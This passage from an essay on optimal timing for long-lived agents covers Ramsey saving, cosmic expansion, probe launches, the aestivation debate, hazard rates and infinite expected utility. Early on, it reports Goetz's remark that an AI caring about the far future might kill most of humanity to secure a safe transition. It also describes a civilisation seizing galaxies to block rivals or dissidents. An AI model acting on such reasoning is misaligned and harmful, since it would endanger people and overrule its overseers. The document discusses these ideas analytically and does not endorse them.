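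Goetz says that 3.3% of the total value comes after the first ten years, but his integral gives 3.3% for the first ten years and 96.7% for the years after. Even after this correction, the distant future adds very little. Half the value comes within about 39 years and 99% within about 121, while the colonists need 50,000 years to reach the edge of the galaxy. If they think a hundred times faster and discount by subjective time, almost all the value does fall within the first ten years, as he calculates.

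Some readers took the result as a reason to reject exponential discounting, because people care what happens 50 years from now. Goetz answered that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind, but another reader pointed out that this holds only when the weights depend on the delay from the present, and Hutter's weights do not.

The same reader objected that investors may trade at market rates without any pure preference for the present. For example, during its 980 years of investment, the time-indifferent gold maximiser values a machine today about 5% more than a machine next year, although it values gold equally in every year. An observer who saw only its trades could mistake it for an agent that discounts at 5%.

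Goetz accepts that caring about the future also causes trouble, because the vast amount of utility there can outweigh any concern for the present. He writes that an artificial intelligence that ignored the far future might neglect space, but it would not kill 90% of the people on Earth for threatening a safe transition.

### Ramsey's saver

The gold maximiser values its millionth bar as much as its first. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey instead assumes that each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. He asks how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever and does not discount later enjoyment. Ramsey calls such discounting "ethically indefensible". He also assumes that the population and its tastes never change and that no disaster destroys its savings.

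He also assumes that enjoyment has a maximum obtainable rate, which he calls bliss. The community may reach bliss with a finite amount of capital, or it may only approach it. Total enjoyment over endless time is infinite, so Ramsey instead minimises the total by which enjoyment falls short of bliss. This total can be finite only if the community reaches or approaches bliss, so a plan with a finite total is infinitely better than one that never approaches bliss.

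If $x$ is consumption, $U(x)$ its utility, $u(x)$ the utility of one more unit, $z$ the rate of saving and $B$ bliss, then, leaving labour aside, Ramsey's rule is

$$z\,u(x) = B-U(x)$$

Saving multiplied by marginal utility should equal the shortfall from bliss. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a simple way to derive this. If a community that saves £$z$ a year spends £1 more this year, it gains $u(x)$ in utility but takes an extra $1/z$ of a year to reach the same level of capital. Everything that follows is postponed by the same amount, so the community spends $1/z$ of a year more at its present level of utility and $1/z$ of a year less at bliss, which loses it $(B-U(x))/z$. At the best level of saving, the gain and the loss are equal.

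Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family whose income is £500 a year. He assigns utilities of 2, 3 and 4 to spending £150, £200 and £300, and sets bliss at 8, which requires spending £5,000. Fitting a curve through the first three points gives the marginal utilities below.

| Spending | Saving | Gain from spending £1 more | Cost of the delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £150 | £350 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
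| £200 | £300 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| £300 | £200 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

The family should spend £200 and save £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* notes that the early generations bear the burden of the faster approach to bliss. Unless the rate of interest is zero, it does not affect how much the family should save out of a given income, because it doesn't appear in the rule. It affects how quickly the savings grow, but the loss from postponing the whole plan depends only on the shortfall from bliss.

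Even so, this family spends £200 in the first year, while the gold maximiser makes no gold for centuries. Keynes's argument explains why. Suppose a gold maximiser's factory can make 100 bars a year now and 1,000 at its ceiling, and every bar has a utility of 1. If it makes 40 bars and invests the rest of its output, making one more bar adds 1 unit of utility but delays reaching the ceiling, which loses (1,000 − 40)/60 = 16 units. If it makes no gold, making the first bar would still lose 10 units, so investing everything is best until the factory reaches its ceiling. The family spends some money early because its first pounds of spending add more utility than the delay loses.

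Diminishing marginal utility does not always prevent endless saving. Ramsey considers a case in which marginal utility is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. With no earnings from labour and a constant rate of interest, a community that doesn't discount should save a share $1/\alpha$ of its income. That share is a quarter if $\alpha$ is 4, half if $\alpha$ is 2, and 91% if $\alpha$ is 1.1. When $\alpha$ reaches 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and the share reaches 100%. There is then no best plan, because utility no longer has an upper limit and saving a larger share always yields more utility in the long run. Ramsey's community avoids endless saving because its enjoyment has a ceiling, an assumption he defends by arguing that economic causes alone could never bring more than a finite rate of enjoyment.

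A person with a finite life saves less than an immortal community with the same capital. A person who lives long enough saves at first and later spends some of the savings, keeping what they want to leave to their heirs, and their consumption rises throughout. Ramsey also considers families that live forever but discount at different rates. In the long run, families with a discount rate below the interest rate reach bliss, and those with a rate above it fall to subsistence. Patient agents in such an economy would therefore end up with most of the resources, even if their goals gave them no special reason to own them.

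Later economists dropped the assumption of a level of bliss. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared endless plans by their running totals, which is the basis of the overtaking criterion. Two years later, David Gale applied a similar comparison to an economy with many goods. He measured each plan against the best steady state the economy could maintain, and looked for the best plan among those whose total shortfall stays finite. This works for an economy whose best steady state is finite, but a factory that can grow by 5% a year forever has no such state.

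A happiness maximiser could resemble either Ramsey's community or the gold maximiser. If it cares about a fixed number of people, each with a limited capacity for enjoyment, it has a reason to make them happy from the start. If it can keep creating new happy minds and adds up their happiness, a larger investment today means more minds later, and the total can grow without limit. In the 1960s, Tjalling Koopmans found a similar difference in a model of economic growth with an ever-growing population. A planner who compares happiness per person can treat all generations alike, but one who weights each generation by its size has to discount the future.

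## A civilisation in a universe that cools and expands

How long the factory should keep growing depended on whether its growth had a ceiling and how much time it had. For a civilisation that can travel between galaxies, we can roughly estimate both from known physics. The space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, and their standard model assumes that its density stays constant. On that assumption, Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Even a signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe.

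The reachable region also shrinks. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Gravity holds our galaxy and its 54 companions together in the Local Group, but after about 150 billion years nothing that leaves the group will be able to reach another group.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
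|---:|---:|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the 55 in the Local Group |

A civilisation that does not discount the future therefore still has a reason to set out early, because it wants the galaxies and can get more of them by leaving sooner.

### What a year of planning is worth

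Each second of delay loses thousands of stars, but an agent that maximises expected utility weighs that loss against what it could gain by waiting. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the civilisation's chance of success, or the quality of what it does in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so a 1% increase in speed brings about 3% more galaxies into reach, which would justify a delay of roughly 150 million years.

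Suppose the civilisation's plan has a 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake, and every thousand years of study halves that chance. The first year of study reduces the chance of failure by about 7 in 100,000, some 350,000 times the fraction of reachable galaxies lost by waiting that year. The benefit of another year falls as the plan improves, and after about 18,400 years it no longer exceeds the loss from waiting. By then the civilisation has lost about four millionths of the reachable galaxies. Like the Go player with a long life, it spends a very small fraction of its lifespan studying, though this is a long time by human standards.

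Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measures the loss from delay in human lives. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, has $10^{13}$ stars, that each star could power $10^{42}$ computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes $10^{17}$ operations a second. The supercluster could then run $10^{38}$ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses about $10^{29}$ lives. If only biological humans are possible, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than $10^{13}$ lives a second.

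These figures assume that the lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that it does not matter when they occur. Bostrom concludes from them that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than moving quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of the total, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures, which count galaxies lost but not wasted starlight, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

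How much the wasted starlight matters depends on the civilisation's technology. If it can use only starlight, each year of delay wastes about one ten-billionth of the lifetime output of a star like the Sun. But a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. For a civilisation that could capture this energy, the lost starlight would be little reason to hurry, though the expansion of the universe would still carry galaxies out of its reach.

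### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation would need very little of its wealth to set out for other galaxies. It might therefore not have to grow for long first. They imagine taking Mercury apart to build mirrors around the Sun. The first mirrors power the mining of material for more, so their number grows almost exponentially, and with a five-year cycle of mining and building the work takes 31 years. The mirrors then power launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from the materials it finds.

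| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

(The counts include only bright galaxies, which is one reason why they are lower than Ord's.)

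The 30-gram machine is a bold assumption. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Even if they took 11,400 years, the civilisation would lose only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency more vulnerable. If space contained ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard for the probes to get beyond the Local Group.

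On these figures, the civilisation should take the time to develop better rockets. Fusion rockets can reach more than six times as many galaxies as fission rockets, while delaying launch by a million years for research reduces the number within reach by 0.02%. The civilisation could also send slow probes immediately and let faster ones overtake them.

Rivals are a stronger reason to hurry, because a rival that arrives first could take a large share of the galaxies rather than just a few each year. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation with no use for the universe might send probes everywhere to stop others, or its own dissidents, from taking it. The probes could guard the resources without using them until the civilisation had decided what to do with them.

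A civilisation needs to understand rockets and dust before it launches anything, but it can study how best to use a galaxy after its probes have arrived. It has more reason to work out its own goals before launch. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that a civilisation may not be able to renegotiate its plan once the probes are under way. If it is unsure about its values, it should equip the probes to serve other values.

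### Sleeping until the universe is cold

A civilisation that has secured its resources still has to decide when to use them. Sandberg and colleagues suggest waiting for over a trillion years. They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, is that the oldest civilisations took what they needed long ago and are now dormant.

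The argument concerns civilisations that want as much computation as possible, and it depends on what it costs to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. The disorder in the memory has to go somewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this takes an energy of at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. A computer can in principle do most of its work reversibly, which avoids this cost, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear new memory.

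Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at a temperature of 2.7 kelvins. At that temperature, erasing a bit costs at least $2.6\times10^{-23}$ joules, so a joule can erase at most $3.9\times10^{22}$ bits. At 0.027 kelvins the same joule could erase a hundred times as many. The background radiation cools as space stretches, but after about 1.4 trillion years it becomes colder than a faint radiation that results from the accelerating expansion itself. This second radiation stays at $2.67\times10^{-30}$ kelvins, so the greatest possible gain from waiting is

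$$\frac{2.7}{2.67\times10^{-30}}\approx 10^{30}$$

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy once the universe has cooled, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

The lowest temperature affects both how much the civilisation gains by waiting and whether it ever has a reason to stop. If the universe kept cooling forever, a joule would always do more work later, and the civilisation would keep waiting, like the immortal owner of the wine that keeps improving. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A constant final temperature removes the paradox, because once waiting brings no more cooling, the civilisation has a reason to begin, just as the factory owner did when the factory reached its maximum size.

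Almost any discounting by calendar time would also remove the reason to wait. A gain of $10^{30}$ over 1.4 trillion years averages about 5 parts in 100 billion a year, so a civilisation that discounted at even one part in a billion a year would compute at once. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a mature civilisation might instead discount by the time it experiences. It would then not discount the gain for time spent in dreamless sleep, however long the sleep lasted.

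In practice the gain would be much smaller than $10^{30}$. Computers warm themselves, so they would have to run extremely slowly to stay cold. At the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would take 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Below about $10^{-8}$ kelvins, which the universe will reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, and further cooling no longer reduces the errors. A civilisation that started computing then would still get about 270 million times as much computation from each joule as it would now.

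### One bit of order erases one bit of error

Charles Bennett, a physicist known for his work on reversible computing, and two co-authors dispute the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019). They argue that the resource to count is negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum, rather than energy, because a computer uses up negentropy when it erases bits. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of space.

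Take two insulated blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 100, that each need one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the disorder from the memory into the cooler block. This can continue until both blocks are at 250 kelvins. The total disorder of the blocks has then increased by

$$\ln\frac{250\times250}{400\times100}\approx0.446 \text{ joules per kelvin}$$

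Each erased bit accounts for $k\ln2$ of this entropy, so the blocks can erase about $4.7\times10^{22}$ bits. The temperature of the background radiation does not affect this number because no heat goes into the radiation. If the insulation holds for a trillion years, the blocks can erase as many bits then as they can today.

Landauer's formula still correctly gives the energy needed to erase information when the disorder goes into surroundings at temperature $T$. Using a simple model, Bennett and colleagues found that waiting would bring the gain that Sandberg and colleagues claim if the civilisation's energy store could do a great deal of work but absorb almost no disorder, so that the disorder could only go into the background radiation. This assumption does not hold, because the actual universe is full of objects at different temperatures that could absorb disorder.

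Waiting does pay in one situation. Suppose the civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature $T_R$. The only difference left to exploit is the one between this matter and the colder background at temperature $T$. If the matter has heat capacity $C$, this difference can erase

$$N=\frac{C}{k\ln2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

bits. With matter at 10 kelvins, the expression in brackets is 1.39 when the background is at 2.7 kelvins and about 3,694 when it is at 0.0027, so waiting allows the civilisation to erase some 2,650 times as many bits. If it uses the difference straight away, its matter cools to the temperature of the background. If it then uses each new difference as soon as one appears, it gets almost nothing more.

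Even then the civilisation may not have to wait. It could build a large insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. This radiation would be a new cold object that could absorb disorder without losing it to space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting brings no benefit until the civilisation controls all accessible matter and has used up every temperature difference within it. The cooling of the universe therefore gives the civilisation another reason to acquire matter, including matter that would otherwise have been useless.

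Bennett and colleagues explain convincingly where the original argument goes wrong, and they report that Sandberg confirmed their summary of it as fair. Ord mentions the criticism in a note but still presents the larger gain, describing it as an upper limit that real hardware may never approach. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the very distant future. Their model treats the background as an unlimited sink for heat, and they warn that both sides' conclusions may fail if a civilisation can reach only a limited amount of radiation.

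If they are right, a civilisation that can store its resources without loss can do the same amount of computation now or later. It then has the same choice as the agent with the button, for which every day was equally good, and a very small risk of losing the resources is enough to make it start now. A patient civilisation would still compute slowly, because a faster computer loses more negentropy to something like friction. But a slower computer has more time to accumulate errors, which limits how slowly it should run. Suppose an operation that takes $\tau$ seconds loses $1/\tau$ units to friction and $0.01\tau$ to errors. The total loss is lowest at 10 seconds, where it is 0.2 units, compared with 1.01 units for an operation that takes one second.

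### Endless thought on a finite supply of energy

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue forever on a finite amount of energy. The idea was to think more and more slowly as the universe cools, with longer and longer periods of hibernation to get rid of heat. In a simplified version, each thought takes place at half the temperature of the one before and needs half the energy. If the first thought takes one unit of energy, the total for an endless series is

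$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=2$$

This would suit an agent very well if it did not discount the future, because the growing gaps between its thoughts would not matter to it. It could start immediately and would never have to stop.

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. In a universe with constant dark energy, his scheme fails because the temperature eventually settles at $2.67\times10^{-30}$ kelvins. Erasing a bit then takes at least $2.6\times10^{-53}$ joules, so a finite supply of energy is enough to erase only a finite number of bits. Some versions of endless computation also need structures that keep growing, and Ord notes that the accelerating expansion prevents this. Anything that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light years from its neighbours can never return or send a signal back.

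The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that eternal conscious life made of matter is implausible in any universe, and they call the endless future that attracted Dyson a "chimera". According to Sandberg and colleagues, one difficulty Krauss and Starkman raise is that a civilisation in a universe whose expansion does not accelerate would receive only a finite number of particles of background radiation and would eventually lose thermal contact with it. Krauss and Starkman allow that extreme gravitational effects might let life or information cross boundaries that now seem absolute. They add that stars will burn out, and matter may decay, long before these ultimate limits apply.

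All of this depends on dark energy staying constant, which is uncertain. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, reported that its measurements, combined with other observations, fit a dark energy that weakens over time better than a constant one. The evidence fell short of the standard physicists require for a discovery. Even if dark energy has weakened, we do not know how it will change in the future.

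If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, galaxies would no longer move permanently out of reach, and a civilisation would have less reason to set out early. The universe might also keep cooling forever. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation that gains from the cold should then wait until its matter starts to decay, or until its own heat matters more than that of its surroundings. If dark energy instead grew stronger and eventually tore everything apart, the civilisation would have to use its resources before then.

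### Computation, happiness and gold

Computation fits the pattern of acquiring at once and producing later only if Sandberg and colleagues are right about the advantage of waiting for a colder universe, or if the civilisation has already used up every other source of order. The location of its matter may also be important, because groups of galaxies eventually lose contact with one another, so a calculation whose parts must all communicate has to take place within one group. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster by bringing matter home from other groups, but this would use up more than 90% of the reachable mass. If the goal is only to maximise the total number of operations, the civilisation can leave the matter where it is and compute everywhere.

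If computers can produce happiness, a civilisation that wanted as much of it as possible would plan much as if it wanted computation. Simulated minds can be happy without hearing from other galaxies, and they wouldn't notice if their thoughts ran a trillion times more slowly. If only biological people can be happy, the cold doesn't help, because they need warmth and food. The civilisation should then settle around stars while they shine and let people live there from the beginning. Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of the galaxies it can ever reach within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, when many small stars will still be burning.

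An agent that makes gold bars gains almost nothing from a colder universe, because the number of bars depends mainly on how much ordinary matter it controls, and cooling does not add any. If it runs out of natural gold, it could in principle turn iron into gold, which takes energy equivalent to about 0.1% of the metal's mass at any temperature of space. Bennett and colleagues extend their argument to projects that rearrange matter, such as galaxy-scale art. When friction is the limiting factor, such projects benefit from waiting only in the same narrow case as computation.

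The gold maximiser still has good reason to acquire matter early. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of its reach, and black holes swallow matter it could have made into gold bars. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes. They suggest a civilisation could reduce this loss by scattering dust into gas clouds, so that the clouds break up into smaller stars.

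Once the agent has the matter, it loses little by waiting, even if it counts bar-years. If protons decay, as some theories predict, they last at least $10^{34}$ years, and a gold bar might last about as long. Delaying all casting by a year would then reduce the agent's total by at most one part in $10^{34}$. A study that raised its yield by a billionth would justify a delay of up to $10^{25}$ years, provided nothing happened to the matter in the meantime.

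## An agent unsure whether the universe will end

An agent that might leave its gold uncast for $10^{25}$ years has to consider the chance that something destroys the ore first. The hazard rate measures this danger as the chance per unit of time that the agent or its world ends, given that it has lasted until then. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them all first. The bird should therefore value the berries less the longer they take to ripen, even if it would enjoy them just as much on any day.

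### A constant danger

Suppose that after each step the universe continues with probability $1-p$ and otherwise ends. The agent receives $u_t$ at step $t$ if the universe lasts that long, and it weights all steps equally. The chance that it is still there at step $t$ is $(1-p)^t$. If $T$ is the last step, the expected total is therefore

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}u_t\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-p)^t\,u_t$$

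An agent with a guaranteed endless future and a discount factor of $1-p$ would maximise the same sum. A time-indifferent agent that faces a 5% risk each year that the universe will end therefore makes the same choices as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.95. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) brought uncertain survival into the theory of saving. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) explains that economists have since understood that the risk of death and a preference for the present enter the utility function in the same way.

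Suppose the Go player has a 5% chance of dying each year, which is a chance $h$ of about 0.1% each week. After $n$ lessons, one more is worthwhile as long as

$$24 \times 0.99^n\,(0.01+0.99h)\ge 90h$$

The first 109 lessons pass this test. The player studies for just over two years and then plays for the rest of its life, losing 10% of its games instead of 30%. Its expected total is about 24,000 units, compared with 16,200 without lessons, although it has a 10% chance of dying before it plays a game.

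This player can expect to live for 1,014 weeks. If it knew it would live for exactly 1,014 weeks, it would take only 99 lessons. After those lessons it would have 915 weeks left, while the player with the constant risk can still expect another 1,014 if it has survived.

Whether a constant risk of the universe ending leads an agent to produce depends on the growth law, as it does with discounting. If a factory grows by 5% a year, a hazard rate of 1% a year is too low for there to be a best date to switch to production, even though the universe is certain to end eventually. If growth is cubic and expansion has to stop when production starts, the same hazard rate makes year 300 the best time to switch. The universe has only a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the plan that maximises expected gold has a 95% chance of producing none.

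### Making the world safer

The equivalence with discounting holds only if the agent can't change the risk. Suppose a course of treatment would permanently halve the Go player's yearly risk of death to 2.5%. An immortal player with a discount factor of 0.95 would have no use for it, but it would raise the mortal player's best expected total from about 24,000 units to 59,300. The mortal player would accept almost 18 years of treatment with no games or lessons, even if the yearly risk of death stayed at 5% until the treatment was complete.

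A time-indifferent agent at risk therefore has reason to invest in safety as well as in resources and knowledge. A gold maximiser might build a vault, or a second factory on another planet, before it casts any gold.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that danger can weaken this incentive. A family can replace members who die, but it cannot survive human extinction. So if its size stays constant and it values its descendants' lives as much as its own, only the risk of extinction makes it give less weight to the future. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should become more impatient, which gives them less reason to pay to prevent it.

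Simple arithmetic supports part of this. An agent that makes one bar a year and faces an extinction risk of $M$ a year expects to make $1/M$ bars. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% adds 11 bars, while lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500. The same reduction therefore adds far fewer bars when the risk is higher. But halving the risk doubles the expected total at any level of risk. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This is hardly an exception for an expected-utility maximiser, because it would never spend resources on a measure that it did not expect to help.

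### Survival as evidence

An agent will rarely know its hazard rate exactly. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that this uncertainty can mean the agent should discount future rewards hyperbolically, rather than by the fixed factor that follows from a known constant rate.

To find the chance of surviving for $t$ years, the agent averages the chance for each possible hazard rate $\lambda$. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's condition for an exactly hyperbolic result. If small rates are the most likely and larger ones steadily less so, according to an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average is

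$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

With $k$ at 5% a year, the agent has an even chance of lasting 20 years. If it does, its expected hazard rate falls to 2.5%, because most worlds with a high hazard rate would have ended by then. It then has an even chance of lasting another 40 years.

To decide whether to take a lesson this week or next, the Go player compares a lesson followed by a week of play with the same two weeks in reverse order. Only the chance of dying between those weeks matters, so the earlier test still applies with the current value of $h$. The player takes 121 lessons and then begins to play. As it gets older and its expected hazard rate falls, it occasionally takes another lesson.

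| Years survived | Expected hazard rate per year | Further years it has an even chance of surviving | Lessons taken so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.3 | 4.5% | 22 | 121 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40 | 176 |
| 80 | 1% | 100 | 264 |
| 980 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 491 |

The player becomes more farsighted with age because of what it learns about the world. An agent with Hutter's discount weights also becomes more farsighted with age, but because of how its goal weights different dates.

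This agent keeps to its plans, even though hyperbolic discounting usually makes agents abandon theirs. Halevy proves that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference has a constant rate, whatever its risk of death. A time-indifferent agent's rate is constant at zero, so it is time-consistent if it updates correctly.

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent planned on Monday to wait for 30 units on Wednesday but took 16 on Tuesday. If its weights of $1/(1+t)$ came from an unknown hazard rate, it would still wait, because surviving until Tuesday would be evidence that the rate is low. The chance of lasting one more day would be $\tfrac13\div\tfrac12$, or two thirds, so the 30 units would be worth 20 on Tuesday, more than the 16 available then. Dasgupta and Maskin make this point against using Sozou's model to explain why people break resolutions,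 since the model predicts that people will become more determined to wait as the date approaches.

The argument also assumes that the agent does not wear out. Halevy notes that people's risk of death rises with age after childhood, so they become more farsighted only if what they learn about their own health outweighs the effects of ageing. The same would be true of a machine whose parts wear out.

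An agent that does not know the hazard rate can have an infinite expected lifespan even though it is certain that its world will end. If its chance of surviving $t$ years is $1/(1+kt)$, with $k$ at 5%, it can expect to be alive for about 79 of the next 1,000 years and 216 of the next million, and this total grows without limit as the period gets longer.

Slightly different beliefs avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* considers survival chances of the form $1/(1+t/\beta)^\alpha$ and proves that the expected total is finite if $\alpha$ is above 1 and rewards have an upper limit. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=40$ years, the expected hazard rate also starts at 5%, but the expected lifespan is only 40 years. The two agents differ mainly in how much probability they give to hazard rates very close to zero, so an agent's plans can depend heavily on beliefs that it has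 almost no evidence for or against.

### Moving the end further away

An agent could also assume that the end is very far off without choosing a date. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, a working paper from the University of California, Riverside, start with a society that ends at a random time $T$. They divide its expected total utility by its expected lifespan, so that the result stays finite, and then let the expected lifespan grow without limit:

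$$\lim_{E[T]\to\infty}\frac{1}{E[T]}\,E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}u_t\right]$$

In the late 1600s Vauban, Louis XIV's defence minister, observed that replanted forests take almost 100 years to become productive and 200 to become fully productive. He added up the costs and benefits without discounting and concluded that only the government and the church could, and should, plant them.

In a model of a fishery, Khan and Stinchcombe find that such a society should aim for the stock that allows the largest permanent catch. Suppose a lake's fish stock grows fastest at 50 tonnes, when it adds 10 tonnes a year. If only 5 tonnes are left, the society can stop fishing until the stock recovers to 50 tonnes and then catch 10 tonnes a year. The years without fish do not make the plan worse, because any finite period has zero weight.

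For the same reason, such a society does as much research as it can before making an irreversible change. Suppose a new furnace design has a 60% chance of adding 3 bars a year forever and a 40% chance of losing 2. Adopting it at once has an expected benefit of 1 bar a year. If research can first show whether the design is good, the society adopts it only if it is, and the expected benefit is 1.8 bars a year. The production lost to research makes no difference as long as the research ends.

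Like average reward, these preferences have the defect of being indifferent to any finite delay. Khan and Stinchcombe also include an example in which the preferences give no guidance at all. An agent can wait for any number of years $n$, then receive one bar a year for $n$ years and nothing after that. If it knows it has $T$ years, it should wait for half of them. If it faces a 1% risk each year, it should wait for 69 years, for an expected 25 bars. The smaller the risk, the longer it should wait. But any plan yields only a finite number of bars, so over endless time its average is zero and all plans are equally good. The results about the largest permanent yield don't apply here, because they depend on being able to get from any situation to any other in a limited number of steps, and this agent can't go back.

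Khan and Stinchcombe also point out that dividing by society's expected lifespan hides the benefit of extending it, because the generations who live in the added years raise both the total and the divisor. For choices that affect how long society lasts, they recommend comparing the undivided totals.

### A small chance of no end at all

So far we have assumed the agent is certain that the universe will end. Suppose instead that it gives a 1% probability to the universe never ending. The problem of comparing infinite totals then returns, because 1% of infinity is still infinite. For a happiness maximiser, the total can even be undefined if the endless future contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering.

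Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* why this threatens any theory that ranks options by expected totals. If every option has some chance of an infinite total, even one in a trillion, no option ranks above another.

If the agent instead finds a way to rank infinite futures, a permanent improvement in the endless universe, such as a second bar every year, outweighs any finite loss in the universe that ends, however improbable the endless universe is. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that any theory in the spirit of maximising expected totals must give infinite improvements this priority. An agent almost certain that the universe will end would then plan mainly for the case in which it doesn't.

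Evidence that the universe will run down does not remove the problem, because evidence about physics rarely justifies assigning exactly zero probability to a universe that never ends. The agent needs a different way to value or compare its options, and each of the main proposals has a drawback.

One option is to put an upper limit on utility. The agent might value a total of $G$ bars at $G/(G+10{,}000)$, which never exceeds 1. The possibility of an endless universe can then add at most its probability to the expected utility, so a one-in-a-trillion chance hardly matters. The agent still treats all dates alike, because only the total counts. But it values each additional bar less than the last, and it becomes extremely cautious once it has plenty. It would value 25,000 guaranteed bars at 0.714, so it would refuse to exchange them for a 70% chance of infinitely many, which it would value at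 0.7.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends another proposal, which is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The agent then has to choose a threshold, and risks below it can add up. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million would ignore a one-in-two-million chance each day that its factory explodes, although the chance of an explosion within 5,500 years is 63%. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose it gives 1% to a universe without end and spreads the other 99% evenly over a thousand possible end dates. With a threshold of 0.1%, it ignores every date and concludes that the universe will never end.

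The overtaking criterion ranks two bars a year above one, though it leaves some plans unranked and sometimes gives no best plan. When the end is uncertain, what happens in the endless universe ultimately decides the ranking, because only that universe still adds to the totals after the last possible end date.

Tarsney and Wilkinson favour comparing only what the agent can affect. Suppose plan A makes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … bars in successive years and plan B makes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … bars. Both totals are infinite, but the plans differ only in the first three years, when A makes two bars and B makes one, so A is better. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares how likely each amount is in each place under each plan, and ignores places where the probabilities are the same.

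This deals well with an infinite universe that the agent can only partly affect. Even if the universe lasts forever, life as we know it may be possible for only a finite period. After that, random fluctuations might occasionally produce new minds. The agent's actions might change which minds appear, but it can't predict how, so the probabilities are the same for all its options and it can ignore these minds when choosing between them.

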